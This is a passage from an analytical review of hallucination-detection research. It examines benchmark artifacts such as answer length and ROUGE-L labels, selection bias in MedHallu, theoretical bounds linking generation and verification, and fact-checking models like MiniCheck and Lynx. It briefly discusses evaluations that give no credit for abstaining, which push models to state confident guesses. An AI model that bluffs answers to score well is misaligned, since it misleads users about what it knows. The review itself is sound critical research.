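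| Is visual loss from amblyopia permanent? | 54 | 14 |

Here the false answers are shorter, the opposite of HaluEval. This may be because the printed instruction to the generator allows at most about five extra words but sets no minimum length. Three items are too few to establish how common the problem is, although Pandit and colleagues describe them as randomly selected. Anyone with the dataset could check by applying the same kind of length rule to all 10,000 pairs.

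Wording may be another cue in MedHallu. The correct answers come from the conclusions of research papers and sometimes sound like them. The correct answer about lace plants contains "we have shown" and "our findings", while the false answer describes a mechanism. A trained detector could learn that an answer that sounds like a research team wrote it is usually correct.

### Text similarity and PARALLAX

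In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that problems of this kind explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They ran 22 detection methods with Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets, including HaluEval and one they call MedHallu. Most of the methods use a model's internal activations, as probes do.

Their control is a baseline that only compares words. It represents each answer by its TF-IDF word counts, which give more weight to words that are rare in the dataset, and computes the cosine similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. They report that it reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.71 on MedHallu. They suspect that a method relies on wording if its AUROC is less than 0.05 above the baseline's.

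The 0.98 is weaker evidence of a surface cue than the length result, because the baseline needs the reference answer, which a detector normally doesn't have. The length rule needs only the answer being judged. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and the false answer is "Lyon". The baseline marks it as false because it shares no words with the reference, "Paris", but a detector without the reference can't tell from the wording that "Lyon" is wrong.

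It is also unclear how the baseline produces these scores, since neither of two readings of its method gives an AUROC of 0.71. The published formula takes a false answer and its reference and returns one number for the pair. If both answers in the pair get that number, the AUROC is 0.5. If the baseline instead compares each answer with the reference, every correct answer that matches the reference gets a similarity of 1, and the AUROC should be close to 1 for any set of such pairs.

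Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval and MedHallu as placing the correct and the false answer together in one prompt, so that the text gives away the label. But in the main HaluEval tests, Li and colleagues showed the model one answer at a time, and the detection prompt that Pandit and colleagues print for MedHallu also contains only one answer. When Li and colleagues did show ChatGPT both versions, its accuracy fell to chance. The criticism therefore applies to studies that put both answers in the prompt, not to the scores in the previous section.

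In the PARALLAX tests, 15 of the 22 methods had an AUROC of 0.58 or lower on HaluEval, and 19 did on MedHallu. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors perform near chance once the artifacts are controlled for. But these low scores come from the datasets where they say the prompt gives away the label. If it did, a trained probe should have found the cue, yet a simplified version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.54 on HaluEval.

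Six of the seven methods that scored higher than 0.58 on HaluEval are Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own. Most of the earlier methods performed badly in this set-up, but that could be due to how Hussain and Kantarcioglu implemented them, so the results don't show that those methods owed their published scores to surface cues.

Their most informative experiment used DRIFT, a probe they designed to track how activations change from layer to layer. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers and 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. They conclude that the artifact accounts for most of the original score. It may account for a lot, but the second test also replaced ChatGPT's deliberate errors with the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the artifact.

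Some of the reported numbers contradict each other:

- DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.890 in a later table of checks.
- On RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied passages, every method supposedly scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The main results include one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.
- The text baseline's AUROC on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, is 0.77 in the main results and about 0.50 in a diagram.

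The HaluBench discrepancy matters because Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat that dataset as freely generated and largely free of wording that predicts the labels. Their best evidence that probes work is an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench. If 0.77 is the right baseline, wording predicts the labels there too. And if the dataset's false answers are altered versions of correct ones, the 0.91 needs the same caution as a high score on HaluEval.

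The MedHallu results may come from a different dataset than Pandit and colleagues'. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite another benchmark, MedHallBench, under the name MedHallu, and say that GPT-4 generated the pairs, whereas Pandit and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B. The 0.71 result is therefore poor evidence about MedHallu.

### When the labels themselves depend on length

Researchers can avoid artificial false answers by letting a model answer questions freely, but then they have to label the answers. Many do this automatically by measuring word overlap with a reference answer. Janiak and colleagues show that this can make the label a measure of answer length.

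The usual measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the answer has n and the reference has m, the score is

F1 = 2L / (n + m).

Researchers then label the answer a hallucination if the score is below a threshold, often 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer shares one of its 12 words with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and is labeled a hallucination.

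With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words can score at most 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 for any answer of six words or more. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", the score is 0.5.

To see how much this affects the evaluation of detectors, Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three collections. They labelled the answers with ROUGE-L and, separately, with GPT-4o mini as a judge that could see the reference. On real Google search questions, with no examples in the prompt, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge.

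The table gives average AUROC across the three collections for Mistral. The length figures are from the preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). Eigenscore measures how much internal representations vary across several sampled answers, and perplexity measures how low a probability the generator assigned to its own words.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 |
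| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length scores higher than every other detector in the table. With the judge's labels, it scores well below semantic entropy, whose score drops the least when the labels change. For Llama, semantic entropy barely changes, from 0.751 to 0.760. Janiak and colleagues say that length can rival complex detectors. This is true of perplexity and Eigenscore on Mistral's answers, but less so of semantic entropy.

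They report, as their headline figure, a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on the search questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower number, and the usual calculation gives a drop of 31%. But an uninformative detector gets 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

In another test, they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. AUROC on the search questions, measured against ROUGE-L labels, rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

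The judge's labels are more accurate than ROUGE-L's, but some are still wrong. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and found that 73.6% of those the judge had flagged were wrong, compared with 40.1% of those ROUGE-L had flagged. Each method caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately chose cases where the two methods disagreed, so these rates don't describe typical answers. The sample must also include some cases where they agreed, because otherwise exactly one method would have caught each wrong answer and the two recall figures would add up to 100%.

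Length carries some information about correctness when a model answers freely. When Janiak and colleagues asked a model for concise answers, the incorrect ones were on average more than twice as long as the correct ones. When they asked for long answers, the two averages were almost identical, at 196.9 and 197.1. A change in the prompt can therefore remove the length signal, even when the labels are good.

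Asking for longer answers also reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 60.4%. Janiak and colleagues take this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination. A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but the judge may also be stricter with longer answers, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### False answers chosen because they fooled a model

MedHallu's selection process creates a different kind of bias. Votes from GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B determined which false answers were kept, and Pandit and colleagues also tested these three models as detectors. The selection favoured false answers that these models tend to miss, which put them at a disadvantage relative to the other detectors.

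A voting model compared two answers, whereas a detector judges one. But if the bias matters, the three voting models should do especially badly as detectors on the items labelled "hard", which fooled all of them. The published scores fit this prediction. When the models are not given the abstract, F1 is lower on the hard items than on the easy ones by 0.346 for Gemma2-9B, 0.337 for GPT-4o mini and 0.331 for Qwen2.5-7B, the three largest drops among the ten general-purpose models.

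The effect looks modest, however. Llama-3.1-8B was not used in the voting, and its F1 still dropped by 0.307. The F1 of Llama3-Med42-8B, one of the medical models, dropped by 0.336. The hard items therefore seem to be difficult for many models, and somewhat more so for the three that selected them. A fairer design would select the items with one group of models and compare a separate group.

The same selection makes it hard to tell how good detectors are in absolute terms. A false answer that fooled none of the three models could enter the dataset only as a fallback, so MedHallu contains fewer easily spotted errors than the generator produced. A low score on it doesn't mean a detector would miss the same share of ordinary medical errors.

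### Does model size matter on MedHallu?

Pandit and colleagues conclude from F1 scores that model size is not necessarily linked to detection ability. Their example, Qwen2.5-3B, flagged most answers as hallucinated and did no better than a rule that flags every answer.

Accuracy gives a different picture of size. The table compares models from the same family, with accuracy calculated as in the previous section.

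| Model | F1 without abstract | Accuracy without abstract | Accuracy with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.499 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.553 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

In all three families, accuracy rises with model size, both with and without the abstract. F1 does not show this trend because the smallest Qwen and Gemma models flagged more answers than the next size up. The selection bias may make the benefit of size look smaller than it is, since Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were two of the three voting models and the smaller models in their families were not.

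The differences without the abstract are small, apart from the jump between the two smallest Qwen models. Size also explains only part of them, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is as large as Llama-3.1-8B but has a calculated accuracy of only 0.56 without the abstract. Still, the results give no good reason to think that a 3-billion-parameter model detects medical errors as well as a larger one from the same family.

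### Wrong labels

All of these scores are valid only if the "hallucinated" labels are correct, and some labels are wrong if "hallucinated" is supposed to mean "false". HaluEval gives this label to some answers that are merely too general, and MedHallu gives it to some true statements that fail to answer the question.

MedHallu's detection prompt also defines one error type confusingly. It describes "incomplete information" as an answer that points out what is not true without providing the correct information. Pandit and colleagues' example of this type, "Penicillin kills bacteria", doesn't fit that description. A judge that followed the prompt closely would accept that answer and be marked wrong. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B did poorly on the incomplete answers.

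In other items, the label depends on a single study. Both answers about lace plants say that mitochondria play a role, but the false one adds that they act through calcium channels and certain enzymes. The correct answer doesn't mention this mechanism, so it neither supports the added claim nor shows that it is false. A detector without the abstract has to judge the biology, and the correct answer alone isn't enough to check that judgement.

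Choosing answers that fool models probably makes wrong labels more common. One reason a model might prefer a supposedly false answer is that the answer is acceptable. Suppose 5% of the generated "false" answers are acceptable, and that a selecting model prefers 80% of these to the reference but only 30% of the answers that really are false. The share of acceptable answers among those it selects is then

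(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.12.

The selection has more than doubled the rate of wrong labels. These percentages are illustrative, but selection raises that rate whenever models pick acceptable answers more often than false ones. HaluEval's filter could have the same effect because it keeps the version that ChatGPT rates closest to the truth.

Wrong labels also limit how well an honest detector can score. If half of a test set carries the label "hallucinated" and a share e of those answers is actually acceptable, a detector that judges every answer correctly gets

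F1 = 2(1 − e) / (2 − e).

If 10% of the answers labeled as hallucinated are actually acceptable and all other labels are right, a detector that judges every answer correctly gets an F1 of 0.947. If 20% are acceptable, it gets 0.889. GPT-4o's F1 on MedHallu was 0.877 when it was given the abstract. Pandit and colleagues don't report a rate of wrong labels, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.877 and a perfect score is due to GPT-4o's mistakes. If the rate were 20%, a detector could score 0.95 only by flagging some acceptable answers.

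## Is recognising a falsehood easier than avoiding one?

Many detectors are language models much like the generators they check. If a model can't avoid writing a false answer, it isn't obvious why a similar model should recognise one. In this section, "hallucination" means a false statement, whether or not a document supports it.

Recognising a falsehood can take less knowledge than avoiding one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A checker given only the season could reject all three answers, although it couldn't supply the date.

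Suppose autumn has 91 days. A writer who knows only that an event happened in autumn, and picks an autumn date, is right about 1% of the time. A checker with the same knowledge accepts every autumn date and rejects the rest. If half the dates are correct and the others are random wrong dates, the checker is right 88% of the time, because 274 of the 364 possible wrong dates fall in other seasons. But if the wrong dates come from the writer, they are all in autumn too, so the checker accepts them and its accuracy drops to 50%.

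### A lower bound on false output

Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that relates avoiding falsehoods to recognising them in a yes/no task they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts from the same distribution as the training data, and half are picked at random from all plausible errors. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can do this task without a prompt by accepting texts whose probability is above a threshold and rejecting the rest. The theorem is roughly that a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on this task.

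For the exact version, let v be the largest number of valid answers that any question has, and w the smallest number of wrong ones. The model accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/w. Let m be the share of test items it misclassifies and g the share of its own output that is false. Then

g ≥ 2m − v/w − δ.

The term v/w is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the absolute difference between the share of the model's own output that it would accept and the share of training examples it would accept. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that questions have the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect more false output when these assumptions fail.

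The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts a wrong answer, it gives that answer a probability above 1/w, so it writes the answer at least twice as often as the test contains it. For valid answers that the model rejects, the proof uses the fact that a calibrated model gives rejected answers the same total probability as the training data do. Valid answers can take up at most v/w of that total, so the rest goes to wrong ones.

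Take a model that answers questions about birthdays. For 80% of the questions it has learned the date and always gives it. The other 20% concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and it picks one of 365 dates at random. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the correct one. It therefore misclassifies half of the test items about these people, and m = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the date and "I don't know", so v/w = 0.0055. The model accepts only the dates it has learned, which make up 80% of both its output and the training data, so δ = 0. The bound is

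g ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 0.0055 − 0 = 0.1945.

The model's actual rate of false output is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.1995, so here the bound is nearly exact.

Now suppose the model outputs "I don't know" for everyone in the second group. Its output contains nothing false, but m is still 0.1 because the model still rejects the correct dates. If the training data always give a date, δ rises to 0.2, since the model accepts an answer that makes up 20% of its output and none of the training data. The bound falls below zero and no longer rules out any error rate.

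For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. This training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a version of the work in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

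A second theorem uses the training data to set a lower bound on the error rate. It extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and applies to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this bound, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is 0.118, which reduces the bound from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, it is 0.005.

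Neither theorem gives the accuracy of a particular detector. The rate m is based on the generator's own probabilities, whereas a separate judge or fact-checking model may have information that the generator lacks. The first bound is only a minimum, so a model that classifies well can still write many falsehoods. For example, the model whose only information is the season misclassifies 12% of the test items, which gives a lower bound of 24% on its false output, but 99% of the dates it writes are wrong. The test also uses random errors, while HaluEval and MedHallu favour false answers that models tend to classify as true.

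### Learning to detect from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn its task from correct examples only. They model this as a game with a known list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it, which they call a language. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, and shows the detector statements from K one at a time, in any order, so that every statement in K eventually appears. The detector can also check whether the language model being tested can produce a given statement.

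After each step, the detector must determine whether the model can produce anything outside K. It succeeds if all its answers are correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could work out from the same examples which language the adversary picked. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that the language can be worked out exactly when every language on the list has a finite "tell-tale" set of statements. No smaller language on the list that is contained in that language may include the whole set.

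Numbers can stand in for statements. Suppose K is either all the positive integers or only the integers from 1 to some n, and the model can produce every positive integer. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector must eventually declare the model sound, or it would fail when K is all the positive integers. Once it does, the adversary repeats the numbers already shown. The detector must eventually change its verdict, because those numbers might be all of K. The adversary then shows the next integer, and can keep the verdict changing forever in this way. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of them also fits inside some range from 1 to n.

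Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each language consists of the multiples of one number, and say that detection is impossible for it. This appears to be a mistake, because the smallest number shown eventually equals the number that defines the language. A detector can therefore identify the language and, by their theorem, detect hallucinations. The theorem doesn't depend on the example, and many other collections do fail Angluin's condition. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

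Detection becomes possible for any countable list of languages if the adversary shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector declares the model sound until it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce. This method only looks up labels, so it can't judge a statement that hasn't appeared yet. The theorem is a reason to include labelled false answers in a detector's training data, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

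The game also differs from ordinary detection because the verdict concerns everything a model could produce, not one answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that a model which gives every text some probability will sometimes hallucinate, so the correct verdict for such a model is known in advance. Being right most of the time also doesn't count as success in the game, though it is all a practical detector needs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether it would be easier to detect that hallucinations exceed some rate.

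They also do not settle what happens when some labels are wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports experiments in which wrong training labels harmed detectors fine-tuned on a whole dataset more than they harmed models given a few labelled examples in a prompt.

The two theories seem to disagree about which task is harder. In a game like Karbasi and colleagues', Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a generator can always learn to produce new true statements, so detection is harder. Kalai and colleagues describe generation as harder. The generator in the game can choose safe statements, whereas Kalai and colleagues' calibrated model has to answer questions about birthdays as often as the training data does. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that generation gets easier as the share of correct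 answers grows. Stating some true fact about France is much easier than judging any claim someone might make about it, but when a question has only one correct answer, checking an answer is easier than producing one.

### The same model as writer and checker

*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as both writers and fact-checkers. FLAN-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, was the least factual of the four writers. Human annotators judged 33.3% of the sentences it completed to be factual, compared with 89.8% for GPT-3.5. But FLAN-T5 did better than GPT-3.5 as a fact-checker. Given ten retrieved Wikipedia passages per claim, it correctly judged 93.8% of the claims in FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, compared with 91.7% for GPT-3.5.

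This comparison favours checking, because the checkers had passages and the writers did not. FLAN-T5 did well mostly by using the passages it was given. Without them, its accuracy on FEVER was 74.4%, compared with 51.7% for calling every claim true.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared the two abilities in models that were given no evidence to consult. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the correct one and to reject a wrong one. All the models learned to check a fact before they could produce it. At some points in training, a model could check facts well above chance but produce almost none of them correctly. When the models were trained further on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers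 collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

They found a similar gap in commercial models. Asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. Asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for an average of 84%. These figures exaggerate the gap, because guessing gets 50% on a yes/no question and almost nothing on a basketball score. Rescaling the checking result so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1 gives 0.68, still higher than 0.50. More reasoning did not close the gap, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

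Recognising a falsehood can also be harder than avoiding one. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models wrote the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a model, used as a checker, would pass an outdated answer that it would no longer write. Current commercial models showed a weaker form of this problem with music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated rank a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten.

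The false scores in the NBA test were altered versions of the true ones, not GPT-5.4's own mistakes, which could be harder for it to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer to testing self-checking by having three models judge each step of their own solutions to maths problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model could match the share it had written correctly without checking anything, by approving every step, and if most of its steps were wrong, it could score higher by rejecting them all.

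### Why evidence makes checking easier

A writer with the same obituary could copy the date, so some of this advantage comes from having the evidence rather than from checking. But a checker can also search with the claim, as Guan and colleagues did to retrieve their passages. A claim usually contains more detail than the question it answers, although a false detail could bring up the wrong passages.

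Guan and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence to see how much it mattered. The table gives percentage accuracy on FEVER and on FM2, a set of claims from a game in which players try to fool each other.

| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5, FEVER | ChatGPT, FEVER | FLAN-T5, FM2 | ChatGPT, FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| The correct passage | 93.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
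| Ten retrieved passages | 93.8 | 92.8 | 82.0 | 79.1 |
| Ten random passages | 64.8 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| One misleading sentence | 9.4 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 28.2 |
| Misleading sentence and correct passage | 48.1 | 58.9 | 29.9 | 43.7 |

ChatGPT wrote the misleading sentences by contradicting true claims and restating false ones. FLAN-T5 scored 9.4% on FEVER, so its answers agreed with the misleading sentence about 91% of the time. This would have been a good result if the task had been to say whether the supplied text supported the claim. ChatGPT's answers agreed with the misleading sentences less often, which Guan and colleagues attribute to its greater reliance on its own knowledge. Adding the correct passage helped both models, but they still did worse than with no evidence.

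## What can a fact-checking model decide, and where does it fail?

Developers also train fact-checking models specifically to compare a claim with a supplied text, as FLAN-T5 in effect did in the last experiment. For these models, and in this section, "hallucination" means content that the supplied text does not support, even if it is true.

### From a document and a claim to a support score

MiniCheck is a small fact-checking model that Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). Its strongest original version is a fine-tuned Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters. MiniCheck takes a document and a claim, usually one sentence of generated text, and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. A score above 0.5 counts as "supported". If a claim comes with several documents, MiniCheck uses the highest score, so one supporting document is enough.

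A single sentence can contain several facts to check. In one example, a generated summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert says, "Weather, I understand," and then tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. The expert disagrees about labour but not about weather, so the interview does not support the whole sentence. To detect the error, a model has to split "experts disagree" into two facts and compare remarks by two speakers.

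According to Tang and colleagues, earlier fact-checking models were poor at this, and existing training data rarely required it. They therefore had GPT-4 write new examples, starting from about 400 claims in Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
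4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. These should no longer support the claim.

One claim is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The supporting document says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled this, but it never gives the figure 3,000. Another document mentions the original 1,500 but not the doubling, so it doesn't support the claimed capacity. A model that only looks for shared words would have trouble telling these documents apart.

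GPT-4 checked the shortened documents and rejected 53% of them because they still supported the claim even with a sentence left out. Tang and colleagues also paired each document with parts of the claim. For example, the document without the doubling still supports the statement about the caravan. The same claim therefore appears with both labels, so a model can't learn the label from the claim alone.

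A second method starts from about 300 news articles, which give the fact-checking model real prose to learn from. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one sentence. The researchers then delete sentences from the source text one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, a human-written entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong.

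Without the synthetic examples, the model's average score on the benchmark described below fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. The elaborate procedure for making them also seems to matter. When Tang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 to add errors to its summaries, a model trained on the results did worse than guessing on examples built from the Wikipedia claims.

Many of the automatic training labels were wrong. Three of the researchers reviewed 80 training examples and agreed on the correct labels. The automatic labels matched theirs for 80% of the examples built from claims and 78% of those built from articles. Individual annotators matched the agreed labels 85% and 88% of the time, respectively, so people also found some of these cases difficult.

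### LLM-AggreFact and the cost of checking

To test MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact, which has about 13,000 test claims with human labels. The texts include news summaries, summaries of interviews and council meetings, and answers from search engines. Models wrote most of the claims without being asked to make mistakes. The researchers left out HaluEval because they considered its deliberate errors unnatural.

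The share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% in one dataset to 77% in another, so a model could get high ordinary accuracy on some datasets by always guessing the more common label. LLM-AggreFact instead uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A model that gives every claim the same label scores 50%.

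The costs below are for checking the whole test set in 2024.

| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore, an earlier fact-checking model | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters | 61.0 | $7.39 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Running MiniCheck cost $0.24, for 18 minutes on a graphics processor rented at $0.80 an hour, while OpenAI charged $107 for the GPT-4 requests. The cost difference matters because one answer can require many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

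The cost gap narrows if GPT-4 judges all the sentences of a summary in one request. On the interview and council-meeting summaries, this lowered GPT-4's cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. Combining requests saves little when every sentence has its own evidence.

MiniCheck matched GPT-4, but GPT-4's own accuracy was modest. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones, and 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. It catches 75 of them but also flags 225 supported claims, so three out of four warnings are false alarms. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 scored 59.2%, not far above guessing.

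### Lynx and the altered answers of HaluBench

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger fact-checking model for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model takes a question, a document and an answer, writes out its reasoning, and then returns "PASS" or "FAIL". Its two versions are Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,400 examples for which GPT-4o wrote the reasoning.

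HaluBench, the benchmark used to test Lynx, contains about 15,000 answers from six sources. For each of four sources, it includes 500 correct answers and 500 others that GPT-4o altered to be subtly wrong but believable, so that only the document would reveal the error. In one football report, a Kansas City kicker scores from 42 yards and a Rams kicker from 41. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams".

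The table gives accuracy in percent. DROP tests reading comprehension, FinanceBench uses company reports, and COVID-QA uses scientific articles.

| Source | Answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (70B) | Lynx (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | 62.2 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 88.4 |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 50.7 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| FinanceBench | 1,000 | 60.9 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 81.4 |
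| DROP | 1,000 | 57.2 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 86.4 |
| COVID-QA | 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 62.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 90.4 |
| Reported average | | 58.7 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 87.4 |

Ravi and colleagues state that Lynx had the highest accuracy on every task, but GPT-4o beat it on RAGTruth and FinanceBench. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations, so a rule that accepts every answer would be right 82.2% of the time. Lynx scored lower than that rule and lower than the Llama model it started from. After the researchers added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, its score rose to 85.8%.

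Lynx's largest gains over Llama were on DROP and COVID-QA, both of which had contributed training examples. On the datasets that had not, Lynx was 0.5 points ahead of GPT-4o on HaluEval and 3.9 points behind it on FinanceBench.

Two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval's questions and inherits their length cue, and most of the remaining hallucinations are altered versions of correct answers. Most of HaluBench is therefore not freely generated text, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu took it to be.

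Most of the altered answers seem to be labeled correctly. Human annotators checked 200 examples and agreed with 94% of the labels. Still, one of the paper's sample hallucinations is "rRT-PCR test" as the answer to which test can diagnose COVID-19, although the passage printed beside it gives the same answer.

### Fact-checking models in 2025 and 2026

The original MiniCheck and Lynx are now mainly of historical interest. Patronus AI, which developed Lynx, has retired it as a product. The company had also released an 8-billion-parameter successor. In *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model*, it claims that this model beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2% on HaluBench.

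MiniCheck's successor has 7 billion parameters and was trained on examples generated by Llama 3.1 405B. It ranked first on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leaderboard added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. Developers use MiniCheck to grade training data for other detectors.

That lead disappeared in a later test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with twelve general models on examples from 14 datasets. On macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4. With nine worked examples in the prompt, o1 scored 88.7.

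MiniCheck did worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, it scored 59.3, compared with 75.1 for o1. Seo and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on claims that combine facts from a chain of Wikipedia articles. The extra data raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0, still below o1's score.

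Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *FaithLens* that their 8-billion-parameter model of the same name outperformed o3 and GPT-5.2 on the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer, a test of multi-step claims. In these tests, o3 averaged 82.1 and GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 76.8 when it answered directly and 84.4 when it reasoned first. These are the developers' own comparisons and include no general model released in 2026, but they suggest that a small model can still compete on this narrow task. FaithLens also explains its verdicts, which MiniCheck does not.

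### When the document is wrong

Even a good fact-checking model will accept a false claim if the document contains the same mistake. For example, a search on the MedHallu question about amblyopia might find both the study the question is based on and an old leaflet that repeats the false answer. The support scores below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Leaflet only | Study only | Both |
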